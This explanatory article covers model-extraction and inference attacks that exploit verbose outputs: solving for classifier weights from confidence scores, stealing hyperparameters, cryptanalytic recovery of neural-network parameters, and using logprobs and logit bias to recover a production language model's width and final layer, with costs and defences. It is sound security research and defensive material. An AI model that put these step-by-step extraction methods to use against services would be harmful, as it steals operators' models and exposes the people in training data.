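# How Verbose Machine-Learning Outputs Reveal a Model's Configuration and Training Data

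## What a model returns and what an outsider can infer from it

People usually use machine-learning models through an interface, such as a web page, an app or a programming interface, that accepts an input and returns an answer. The answer often contains more than the user needs. A program that sorts animal photographs may need only the word "cat", but the service behind it may also return the probability of "cat" to eight decimal places, the probability of every other animal and the model's version number. This surplus, whether extra fields, extra digits or longer text, is called verbosity. It matters for security because much of it comes directly from the model's internal calculation, and someone who collects enough of it can sometimes infer how the operator built and configured the model or what data the model learned from.

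The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists "model or data disclosure" as a threat in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), defining it as the possible leakage of all or part of the information about a model. Its example is a model whose outputs are "so verbose that they give information about its configuration", and it also mentions leakage of sensitive data. The report names "too much information about the model given in its outputs" as a weakness behind both data disclosure and model disclosure, though most of the causes it lists are unrelated to outputs, such as poor access control, staff mistakes and contracts with careless third parties.

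What ENISA calls oracle attacks also exploit this weakness: an attacker sends a series of carefully chosen inputs and studies the answers. ENISA lists these attacks separately from disclosure but notes in a footnote that they may count as a form of it. The two differ little in practice, since an oracle attack is mostly a methodical way of collecting what a verbose interface returns.

### From input to output

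Take a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and let the classes be cat, dog and fox. A user uploads a photograph. The software converts it into a list of numbers, and the model's layers transform that list into a succession of internal vectors. From the last of these vectors the final layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the model passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

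$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and the sum runs over all classes. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These probabilities are the confidence scores, and the whole list is the confidence vector. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, here cat.

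Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit does not change the probabilities. Each exponential becomes $e^{z_i + c} = e^c e^{z_i}$, and the factor $e^c$ cancels because it is in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so nobody can recover the logits themselves from the confidence vector.

An outsider can calculate the differences between logits from the probabilities. Dividing one probability by another removes the shared denominator, which gives $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. For example, the scores 0.6652 for cat and 0.2447 for dog show that their logits differ by 1.000. If the service rounds the scores to 0.67 and 0.24, the estimate becomes 1.03. Numerical precision therefore counts as verbosity, because each extra decimal place reveals more about the internal calculation.

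A language model ends with the same step but applies it to a far longer list. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal vector from them. The length of this vector is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary, which commonly contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The serving software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

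The operator's instructions to the model, called the system prompt, usually come before the user's message and so influence every logit. The operator's decoding settings control how tokens are selected. Temperature, for example, is a number that divides every logit before softmax, and a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens.

Language-model interfaces that report probabilities generally report them as logarithms, or logprobs. For example, a probability of 0.665 has a logprob of −0.41. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the second term is the same for every token. A complete list of logprobs therefore contains every logit (after any temperature), shifted by the same unknown number.

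### The kinds of output, and how much each can carry

An interface can return anything from a label alone to much more detailed output. The table lists outputs roughly from least to most detailed and gives the maximum number of bits each could carry, assuming for illustration ten classes, 32-bit scores, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Output | What the user receives | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
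| Label | The predicted class | 3.3 bits |
| Top few scores | The three likeliest classes with their scores | about 105 bits |
| Full confidence vector | A score for every class | 288 bits |
| Logprobs | A value for every token in the vocabulary, at one position | about 1.6 million bits |
| Free text | An answer of 500 tokens | about 7,800 bits |
| Explanation | A weight for each of 20 input features | 640 bits |
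| Reasoning | 2,000 tokens of intermediate text | about 31,000 bits |
| Diagnostic messages | Error texts, version numbers, internal scores | depends on the fields |

A choice among $n$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a label from ten classes carries at most about 3.3. A full vector of ten confidence scores must sum to one, so the tenth score follows from the other nine, and nine 32-bit numbers can hold at most 288 bits. An attacker who sees only labels needs at least 87 queries to receive as many bits as one full vector could hold. Rounding the scores to two decimal places leaves 101 possible values for each and lowers the limit for nine of them to about 60 bits.

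These figures are upper limits on what a single answer can disclose, and they are poor guides to how much it actually leaks. Real scores use far fewer than all the possible 32-bit patterns. When a classifier is confident, for example, nine of its ten scores may be close to zero. Much of the remaining information reflects the input, which the user already knew, and repeating a query to a deterministic model yields nothing new. A small output can still do great damage, since a telephone number takes up only a few tokens. Finding out what an answer discloses requires carrying out an attack.

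In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues compared five prediction services and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision confidence scores along with the label, while PredictionIO did not. BigML also gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data, so they did not have to infer these statistics.

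Diagnostic output is the easiest kind to overlook because nobody designs it as part of the answer. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Discover AI Model Outputs* covers class scores that appear in logs or interface responses, even though the system does not need them to function and its makers never meant end users to see them.

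An email filter made by the security company Proofpoint wrote spam scores into message headers. According to the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, anyone who collected those scores could build a "copy-cat" classifier and use it to craft emails that the filter would rate favourably. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, because the exposed number was an interim score, the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also ran a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint has reason to play down a flaw in its own product, but its arguments are specific and the official record gives the same 3.7. The company also said that customers could remove the header without affecting how well the product worked, which means the filter did not need to expose the scores.

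### Configuration and training data

A model's output can leak two kinds of information, configuration and training data, and each leak harms different people. Configuration means the non-public facts about how an operator has built and serves a model: its parameters, layer sizes, number format, decoding settings and system prompt. Training data means the records the model learned from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same division in its taxonomy of attacks, which separates model privacy attacks from data privacy attacks.

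A configuration leak mainly harms the model's owner. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* describes the usual method of theft, in which the attacker queries the service repeatedly and uses the answers as labels to train a separate model that imitates the first. The attacker then no longer pays for each query, and the owner has lost intellectual property. People who rely on the model for protection can be harmed too. For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can privately practice getting past it, and the filter's users receive the spam.

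Leaked training data harms the people the records describe, many of whom have never used or heard of the service. MITRE's *Invert AI Model* covers attackers who use confidence scores to reconstruct sensitive features of those records. NIST lists more aims, including inferring whether a record was in the training set, inferring a sensitive attribute of a known record, and estimating properties of the data as a whole. Membership alone can reveal something sensitive. If all the records belong to patients of an addiction clinic, for example, learning that someone's record is in the training set reveals that they were a patient there.

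The division between information about the model and information about its training data is useful, but the two overlap. Tramèr and colleagues point out that many attacks on training data work better once the attacker has the model itself, so stealing a copy can be a first step towards learning about the training records. In some types of model, the parameters directly incorporate those records. In a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of branching tests, a confidence score reflects how many training records on the same branch had the predicted label, so it describes both the model and the data.

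### The attacker's position

An attacker needs only the access any customer has, which security researchers call query access. NIST's *query access* glossary entry defines this as the ability to send queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations. If the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers, the attack is called a black-box attack. NIST considers such attacks the most practical kind because they rely only on interfaces that exist for normal use.

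Attackers with that access still differ in what they can submit and what data they hold. Some interfaces accept the exact list of numbers the model will process. Others accept only raw material, such as a document, and convert it by a method the attacker may not know. Some attackers also have data drawn from the same distribution as the training set, which is one of the assumptions NIST classes as grey-box. For example, someone probing one bank's credit model might have another bank's loan records.

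An attacker can make only a limited number of queries. Price was a weak limit in the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Google's minimum price in 2016 was 50 US cents per 1,000 queries, so 100,000 queries could cost as little as 50 dollars. The risk of being noticed may be a stronger limit. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) advises operators to log queries and slow down suspicious users, because attacks on training data often involve repeated queries at a much faster rate than a typical user's. An attacker can also query slowly, so OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a guide from an open community of software-security specialists, recommends monitoring that can detect attacks that unfold over time.

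### Returning less

Operators can limit what outsiders infer by returning less information. ENISA lists "reduce the information given by the model" as a security control and gives the example of a classification service that returns the predicted class but withholds the probability. Operators can also vary the level of detail by user. ENISA justifies the control mainly as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err, but its annex also names it as a control for model disclosure and data disclosure.

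NCSC similarly asks whether an end user needs the model's confidence to several decimal places or whether a simple classification would do. Its suggestions include keeping the detailed values for internal audit and showing them on a dashboard that people can read but programs cannot easily query. It also acknowledges that withholding detail has a drawback, because users who can see more of a model's output can notice sooner that the model is misbehaving. Sometimes users need the detail itself, as when a rejected loan applicant asks for the reasons.

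It is unclear how well the popular remedy of returning less detail works. ENISA, which recommends it, warns that in many cases "minimal information is sufficient to mount attacks", and adds in a footnote that attackers may get round the control by sending more queries. NCSC agrees that attacks based on the bare output exist, though it calls them technically harder. If extra queries can make up for the missing detail, as they did when Tramèr and colleagues copied classifiers from labels alone, the control makes an attack take more queries, and its value depends on how many the attacker can send and whether the operator notices. If the answer itself contains the secret, as when a language model outputs someone's telephone number, hiding the scores doesn't help. The operator has to filter the text or limit what the model learns, for instance with differential privacy, a training method that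 puts a mathematical bound on the influence of any single record.

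## Recovering a classifier's parameters from its confidence scores

A classifier calculates a confidence score from the user's input and its own parameters. The user knows the input and the score, so if they also know the form of the calculation, only the parameters are unknown, and every answer supplies at least one equation for them. Tramèr and colleagues copied several kinds of classifier by collecting enough answers and solving for the parameters, a method they call equation solving.

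### Logistic regression

The method is simplest for logistic regression, a common model for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the offset), and turns the total into a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the offset. Rearranging the formula gives

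$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and the service returned $p$, so this is a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns. If the scores are exact, $d+1$ queries are enough to recover the parameters, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two features, and so three unknowns. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Score | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
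|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.0474 | −3 | $w_2 + b = -3$ |

The first row gives the offset, −1. Substituting it into the other two rows gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -2$. The attacker can now work out the score for any input without paying for it. For example, the input (1, 1) gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so its score is 0.2689. But if the attacker had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the second feature would have been zero every time and $w_2$ would have remained unknown.

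Now suppose the service returns only a label, "yes" if the score is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The same three queries return no, yes and no, which shows only that $b$ is negative, $w_1 + b$ is positive and $w_2 + b$ is negative. Weights of 10 and 0 with an offset of −5 also satisfy these conditions, but that model returns "yes" at (1, 1), where the real one returns "no". Even labels for every possible input would not determine the scale of the parameters, because multiplying all three by ten changes the scores without changing any label.

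Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every tested input, and their scores differed by less than a billionth. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch, since none depends on an earlier answer. The number of queries needed grows with the number of features, not with the amount of training data, so copying a model can cost far less than training it.

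### More classes and small neural networks

A model with several classes returns several scores per query, so each query gives the attacker several equations. These are harder to solve because every score depends on every class's weights through the softmax denominator. For a plain softmax model, the attacker could recover linear equations by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two scores, which equals the difference between their logits. This doesn't produce linear equations for a neural network, because its logits are non-linear functions of its parameters.

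Tramèr and colleagues used a numerical method for both. The attacker guesses all the parameters, calculates the scores that guess would produce for the queried inputs, and adjusts it to reduce the mismatch with the scores the service returned, repeating until the mismatch stops falling. With a small penalty on large weights, multiclass regression has a single best solution, which the procedure finds. For a neural network, the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

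Extra queries largely made up for this. One network had 20 hidden units (intermediate values between input and output) and 2,225 parameters. A copy built from 1,112 queries matched its predictions on 98.2% of test records but on only 94.3% of inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. With 11,125 queries, five per parameter, both figures exceeded 99.9%.

Kernel logistic regression, a rarer type of model, scores an input by comparing it with stored training records, so some of the unknowns an attacker solves for are those records. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits, and their solution revealed information about the individual images. None of the services they examined offered this type of model.

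### Decision trees

Equation solving fails for decision trees because every input that reaches the same leaf (the end of a branch) gets the same label and score, so small changes to the input usually leave the score unchanged. The attacker can instead use the score to identify the leaf, since probably only one leaf gives a particular label with a score such as 0.8713.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate their path-finding attack with a tree that sorts objects by size and colour. The attacker submits a red object of size 50 and notes the answer, then tries sizes 0 and 100. Both answers differ from the first, so the tree splits on size. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval and finds that the original answer holds for sizes above 40 and up to 60. Trying the other colours shows that it holds only for red. The attacker then has the complete rule for one leaf and can explore other leaves by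 starting from each new answer found during the search.

The attack can miss a split when the leaves on either side share a label and score. A tree built from a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the copy matched it on 92.5% of test records. BigML's interface allowed a more accurate attack because it accepted inputs with features left blank, returned the result for the node where a blank feature stopped the path, and listed the features used along the way. An attacker could start with an empty input and uncover the tree from the top down. This version's copy of the steak tree matched the original on 100% of test records, and for a tax data set it cut the queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

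### Attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attacks over the internet against models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts. The table shows those results alongside some from models they queried locally.

| Target | Where it ran | Queries | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class regression, 530 parameters | Locally | 530 | 100% |
| Neural network, 2,225 parameters | Locally | 11,125 | 99.96% |
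| Regression on handwritten digits | Amazon | 650 | 100% |
| Regression on income data | Amazon | 1,485 | 100% |
| Credit-risk tree with 26 leaves | BigML | 1,150 | 100% |

The Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 US cents, and the BigML attack took about ten and a half minutes, most of it spent waiting for responses.

Amazon's service complicated the attack by sorting each numeric feature's values into bins, each with its own weight. The attackers found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the score. Amazon had chosen the edges to put an equal share of the training records in each bin, so they also revealed how each feature's values were distributed in the training data.

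The attackers knew from the start which features the model accepted and their permitted ranges, and in most cases the services published the type of model. Where Amazon's documentation lacked details, they guessed, extracted a copy of the model under each guess, and kept the copy that correctly predicted the service's other answers. They did not need any of the training records.

### Inferring how a model was trained

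The parameters can in turn reveal settings used in training. Many training algorithms minimise the error on the training data plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on large weights, where the number $\lambda$ is called the regularisation hyperparameter. Finding a good $\lambda$ means training the model many times with different values, so a company may want to keep its chosen value secret.

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to calculate it. At the end of training the weights sit at or near a minimum, where the slope of the whole expression is zero. If $g$ is the slope of the error with respect to the weights and $r$ the slope of the penalty, then $g + \lambda r = 0$. Someone who knows the data, the algorithm and the weights can calculate $g$ and $r$, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only unknown. Each weight supplies one equation, and the best overall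 fit is

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{r\cdot g}{r\cdot r}$$

A model with one weight $w$ and one training record shows why this works. Let the input be 1 and the correct output 3, and let training minimise $(3-w)^2 + \lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty the weight would be 3, and a stronger penalty pulls it further below 3. If the trained weight is 2, setting the slope to zero gives $-2(3-2) + 2\lambda\cdot 2 = 0$, so $\lambda = 0.5$.

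For the regression algorithms that Wang and Gong tested, the estimates of $\lambda$ were within 0.01% of the true value. The error grows as the weights move away from the exact minimum, so the method is less accurate for models whose training stops early. The attacker must also have the training data, which is an unusual requirement. A customer who uploads data to a training service and wants to avoid paying for the search for $\lambda$ would meet it.

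Wang and Gong took the role of that customer on Amazon. They trained a model on 3% of their data and used 200 queries to solve for its weights. They then calculated $\lambda$ and used that value to train on all the data. This cost $0.16 in total, compared with $1.02 for the full service, and accuracy differed by less than 1%.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) inferred a wider range of settings by learning from examples. The researchers trained thousands of networks to classify handwritten digits, varying 12 attributes such as the number of layers, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the portion of data used. They sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of these networks and trained a separate model, the metamodel, to predict the attributes from the outputs. They tested the metamodel on 1,000 networks that were not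 used to train it.

The metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It detected max-pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each patch, with 94.9% accuracy. It identified the optimiser with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The average fell to 39.5% when the networks returned only their top label.

Choosing better inputs raised the average accuracy with full confidence scores to 80.1%. Oh and colleagues also designed a single image that networks with max-pooling tend to label "1" and networks without it tend to label "0". The label a network gave this image predicted with 94.8% accuracy whether it used max-pooling.

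This attacker needs no training records from the target but needs many comparable models with known settings. Training 10,000 digit classifiers took 40 days on one graphics processor. The metamodel also did worse on unfamiliar designs. When the targets had more layers than any network it was trained on, the version with designed inputs kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing. For classifiers of ordinary photographs, Oh and colleagues used 19 existing networks and predicted with 90.4% accuracy which of five design families a network belonged to.

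### Exact recovery of neural networks

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a copy can agree with a network on nearly every test input and still have different parameters. A separate line of research tries to recover the parameters themselves, using methods from code-breaking. Some ambiguity always remains, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the goal as recovering an equivalent network, one that gives the same output as the original for every input.

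Most of these attacks target networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Between the points where neurons switch on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. When the attacker's input crosses the switching point of one first-layer neuron, the slope of the output changes by a multiple of that neuron's weights. For example, if the output's slopes with respect to two inputs are 1 and 1 on one side of the point and 7 and −1 on the other, the change is (6, −2), so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. The attacker must still work out which side is "on", then repeat this for every neuron in the layer before moving to the next layer.

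The attacker estimates slopes from tiny differences between outputs, so the accuracy of the recovery depends heavily on numerical precision. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, measured the effect of precision on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. With 64-bit arithmetic, the recovered weight ratios for each neuron were essentially exact. At 32 bits, combining all ten outputs cut the error by a factor of 13 to 18 compared with using one output, with no extra queries, because each output provides another measurement of the same ratios. At 16 bits, fewer than 3% of the switching points they tried were usable.

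Deeper networks are also harder to recover, because errors in one layer spoil the recovery of the next. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), an attack on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons had recovered 6 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth after 36 hours. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced such failures to two causes: the attacker's measurements left some weights undetermined, and switching points from deeper layers looked like those of the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. The copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on 73% of the input space. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers and receives raw outputs calculated in 64-bit arithmetic.

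An attacker can extract a very small network without seeing its raw outputs. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used labels alone to extract trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. Attacks on larger networks have required stronger assumptions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reports an attack on an image classifier with hidden layers of up to 256 neurons, but assumes that the attacker has already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. That classifier labeled only 52% of its test images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best modern network the paper cites.

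*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the efficient query attacks on ReLU networks do not apply to its own larger image models, which calculate in 16-bit numbers. A different, later method can handle 16-bit arithmetic in part of a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in which many similar blocks are stacked on one another. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a working equivalent of one complete block with up to 1.05 million parameters. At the largest size, they needed 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. The copy's output error was at most about 0.8% in the less precise of two 16-bit formats, and far smaller at 64 bits.

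Customers of a language model do not have the access this attack requires. Zheng and colleagues could feed the block any vectors they liked and read its complete output vector. A customer can only submit text, which the software converts into vectors from a fixed list, and sees only what emerges after the last block. The attacker would have to separate the effects of dozens of blocks without observing any of them directly, and might not know their dimensions. The attack would also take 26 billion queries for a model with 100 billion parameters, even at 0.26 queries per parameter. The last layer is more exposed, because an interface that reports token probabilities reveals much of what that layer calculates.

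## Recovering a language model's width, last layer and number format

A language model's last layer computes its logits as

$$z = Wh$$

where $h$ is the final internal vector, whose length $d$ is the model's width, and $W$ is a matrix with one row per token and $d$ columns. Vocabularies are usually much larger than widths, so a model might turn 4,096 internal numbers into 100,000 logits. Those logits cannot vary independently, because the same 4,096 numbers determine all of them. Anyone who collects enough lists of logits can work out how many internal numbers there are.

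### How logits reveal the width

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2. One prompt leads to the internal vector (1, 2), and the last layer computes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A second prompt produces the internal vector (2, 1) and the logits (2, 1, 3, 1). An outsider who sees only the logits can still test whether the width is 2. If it is, every further output must be a linear combination of the first two.

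Suppose a third output begins with 4 and 5. The only combination of the first two outputs that gives those numbers is twice the first plus the second. The other two logits must then be 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 and 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, and the model does return (4, 5, 9, −1). If the third logit had been 8, the width would have to be at least 3.

The toy model's outputs all lie on a plane inside a four-dimensional space. The outputs of a model of width $d$ lie in a subspace of at most $d$ dimensions, however large its vocabulary.

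Interfaces usually return logprobs, which differ from the logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same limit applies to probabilities. An attacker can remove the constant by subtracting each list's average from its entries. For example, (1, 2, 3, −1) and (101, 102, 103, 99) both become (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25). After this step, the third list in the toy case is still twice the first plus the second.

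Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned the argument into an algorithm:

1. Send more random prompts than the model's width could plausibly be.
2. Stack the resulting logit vectors into a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread along a series of perpendicular directions, from the largest spread to the smallest.
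4. Find where the singular values drop by the largest factor, and count the values before the drop.

The three toy outputs have singular values of 12.24, 1.80 and 0, so the width is 2. In a real model, rounding errors make the later values tiny instead of zero, so the algorithm looks for a sharp drop.

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose widths anyone can check. On Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, no drop in the singular values appeared until they had collected more than 2,048 outputs. Further outputs added no more large singular values. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested.

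The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757 because its internal vectors used only 757 directions at the model's usual numerical precision. The other 11 directions showed up when the researchers ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, but they were very weak. The attack therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its width.

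Low precision did not otherwise protect the width. Carlini and colleagues compressed the weights of LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

Most language models rescale the internal vector just before the last layer, and a variation on the algorithm reveals which method they use. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, while its main alternative, RMSNorm, does not. LayerNorm models usually then add a fixed vector, which hides the missing dimension. The attacker can cancel this vector by subtracting the average output over all prompts. If the model uses LayerNorm, the measured width then falls by one. Carlini and colleagues saw this fall in the outputs of ada and babbage, two OpenAI models.

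### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

When Carlini and colleagues ran their attack, OpenAI's interface reported logprobs for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a logit-bias option, which let users add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers could use this option to block certain words or steer the text, but an attacker could also use it to push any token into the top five and read its logprob.

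The bias also changes the softmax denominator, so the attacker compares each promoted token with a reference token, $R$, the likeliest token when there is no bias. Suppose the attacker adds $B$ to the logit of token $i$. If $S$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after this change, the two reported logprobs are

$$y_R = z_R - \ln S \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_i = z_i + B - \ln S$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $\ln S$ and gives

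$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Carlini and colleagues print $B$ with a minus sign in this equation, which appears to be a slip. The version here matches the corresponding formula in Finlayson and colleagues' paper.

With the toy logits (1, 2, 3, −1), the third token is the most likely, so it serves as the reference. Adding 10 to the fourth token's logit raises it from −1 to 9, and the interface returns logprobs of −6.0037 for the reference and −0.0037 for the fourth token. The formula gives −6.0037 + 0.0037 + 10 = 4, which is the difference between the original logits, 3 and −1.

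With five logprobs per answer, each query compares the reference token with four others. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. An attacker who wants only the width can skip most of these queries, because the algorithm works on any set of tokens larger than the width.

Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get logprobs for several prompts from one query. They gave one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then repeated the first token, and at each step the interface returned the logprobs of the other four. Each repetition made the text one token longer, so the longer text acted as a new prompt.

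Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service sometimes gave different answers to the same query. They suggest that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. Biasing other tokens does not change the gap between these two tokens' logprobs, so they could use the gap to identify which copy had answered. Under their assumptions for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this raised the estimated cost of mapping the full output space from $512 to $2,724.

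The reference method finds every logit relative to $R$ but not the constant that all the logits share. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that an attacker can sometimes recover the constant too. Computers can represent only certain numbers, and the gaps between them change at powers of two. The rounding error in the sum of a logit and a bias therefore depends on the logit's absolute size and can change which token the model selects.

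### Results from OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the width they found for each.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
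| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the complete last layers of ada and babbage thus cost less than $20 in total. The researchers did not extract the other three layers, to keep those weights secure. Their headline estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version; the 1106 version would have cost about four times as much. They withheld both widths at OpenAI's request. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

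Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and published a width estimate for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, 0125, which they queried in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the width was 4,096, arguing that designers often choose powers of two and that corrupted outputs can only make the width look larger than it is. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

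Their measurements directly support only an upper limit of about 4,650. The argument from powers of two is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and the open model GPT-2 XL has a width of 1,600. Corrupted outputs are a possible explanation, but the researchers did not observe them. The same team later used 4,650 as an upper limit when estimating the cost of another attack.

### What the recovered layer leaves unknown

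Carlini and colleagues describe their copy of the last layer as exact "up to symmetries". The algorithm that finds the width also produces a matrix $\tilde W$, which is related to the true one by

$$\tilde W = WG$$

where $G$ is an unknown square matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. The attacker cannot determine $G$ from this, because different last layers can produce identical outputs if the internal vectors differ to match.

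For example, suppose the toy model's matrix had the rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) and its internal vector were (−1, 2) instead of (1, 2). The logits would still be (1, 2, 3, −1). The attacker sees only the logits, so they can't tell which version is the real one.

The attacker therefore knows which outputs the model can produce, but not the coordinates that its earlier layers use. For ada, $G$ has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, or about a million unknown numbers. To check their copies, Carlini and colleagues found the $G$ that best matched them to the true weights, which left an error of about 0.0005 per weight for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In their tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix was off by about 0.02.

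The rescaling step before the last layer lets an attacker remove some of the ambiguity. Apart from small adjustments, this step gives every internal vector the same length, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, a squashed ball in many dimensions. An attacker who works out the exact ellipsoid from the outputs can narrow $G$ down to a rotation or reflection. The attacker then knows the lengths of the rows of $W$ and the angles between them, but not which way they point. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the common designs they studied, no attack based on the logits alone can remove the remaining ambiguity.

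Fitting the ellipsoid is much harder than finding the width. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that fitting it for babbage-002 would take about 1.2 million outputs and cost $1,056. For gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a width of 4,650, it would take 10.8 million outputs and cost $150,699. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Extrapolating from small models, they calculated that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

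Carlini and colleagues suggest another possible way to find $G$. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, which limits each weight to a few values, and probably only one $G$ would make every weight match an allowed value. Finding this $G$ is computationally very hard in general, though particular cases might be easier.

### Identifying a model by its outputs

Even without $G$, the set of possible outputs identifies a model. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. An output of (1, 2, 4, −1) breaks the first rule, so it must have come from a different model.

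Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia-70M, an open model whose developers published many copies saved during training. They took an output from the copy saved at training step 120,000 and measured how far it lay from the output space of each copy. It fitted only the output space of the copy that produced it, not those of the copies saved just before or after.

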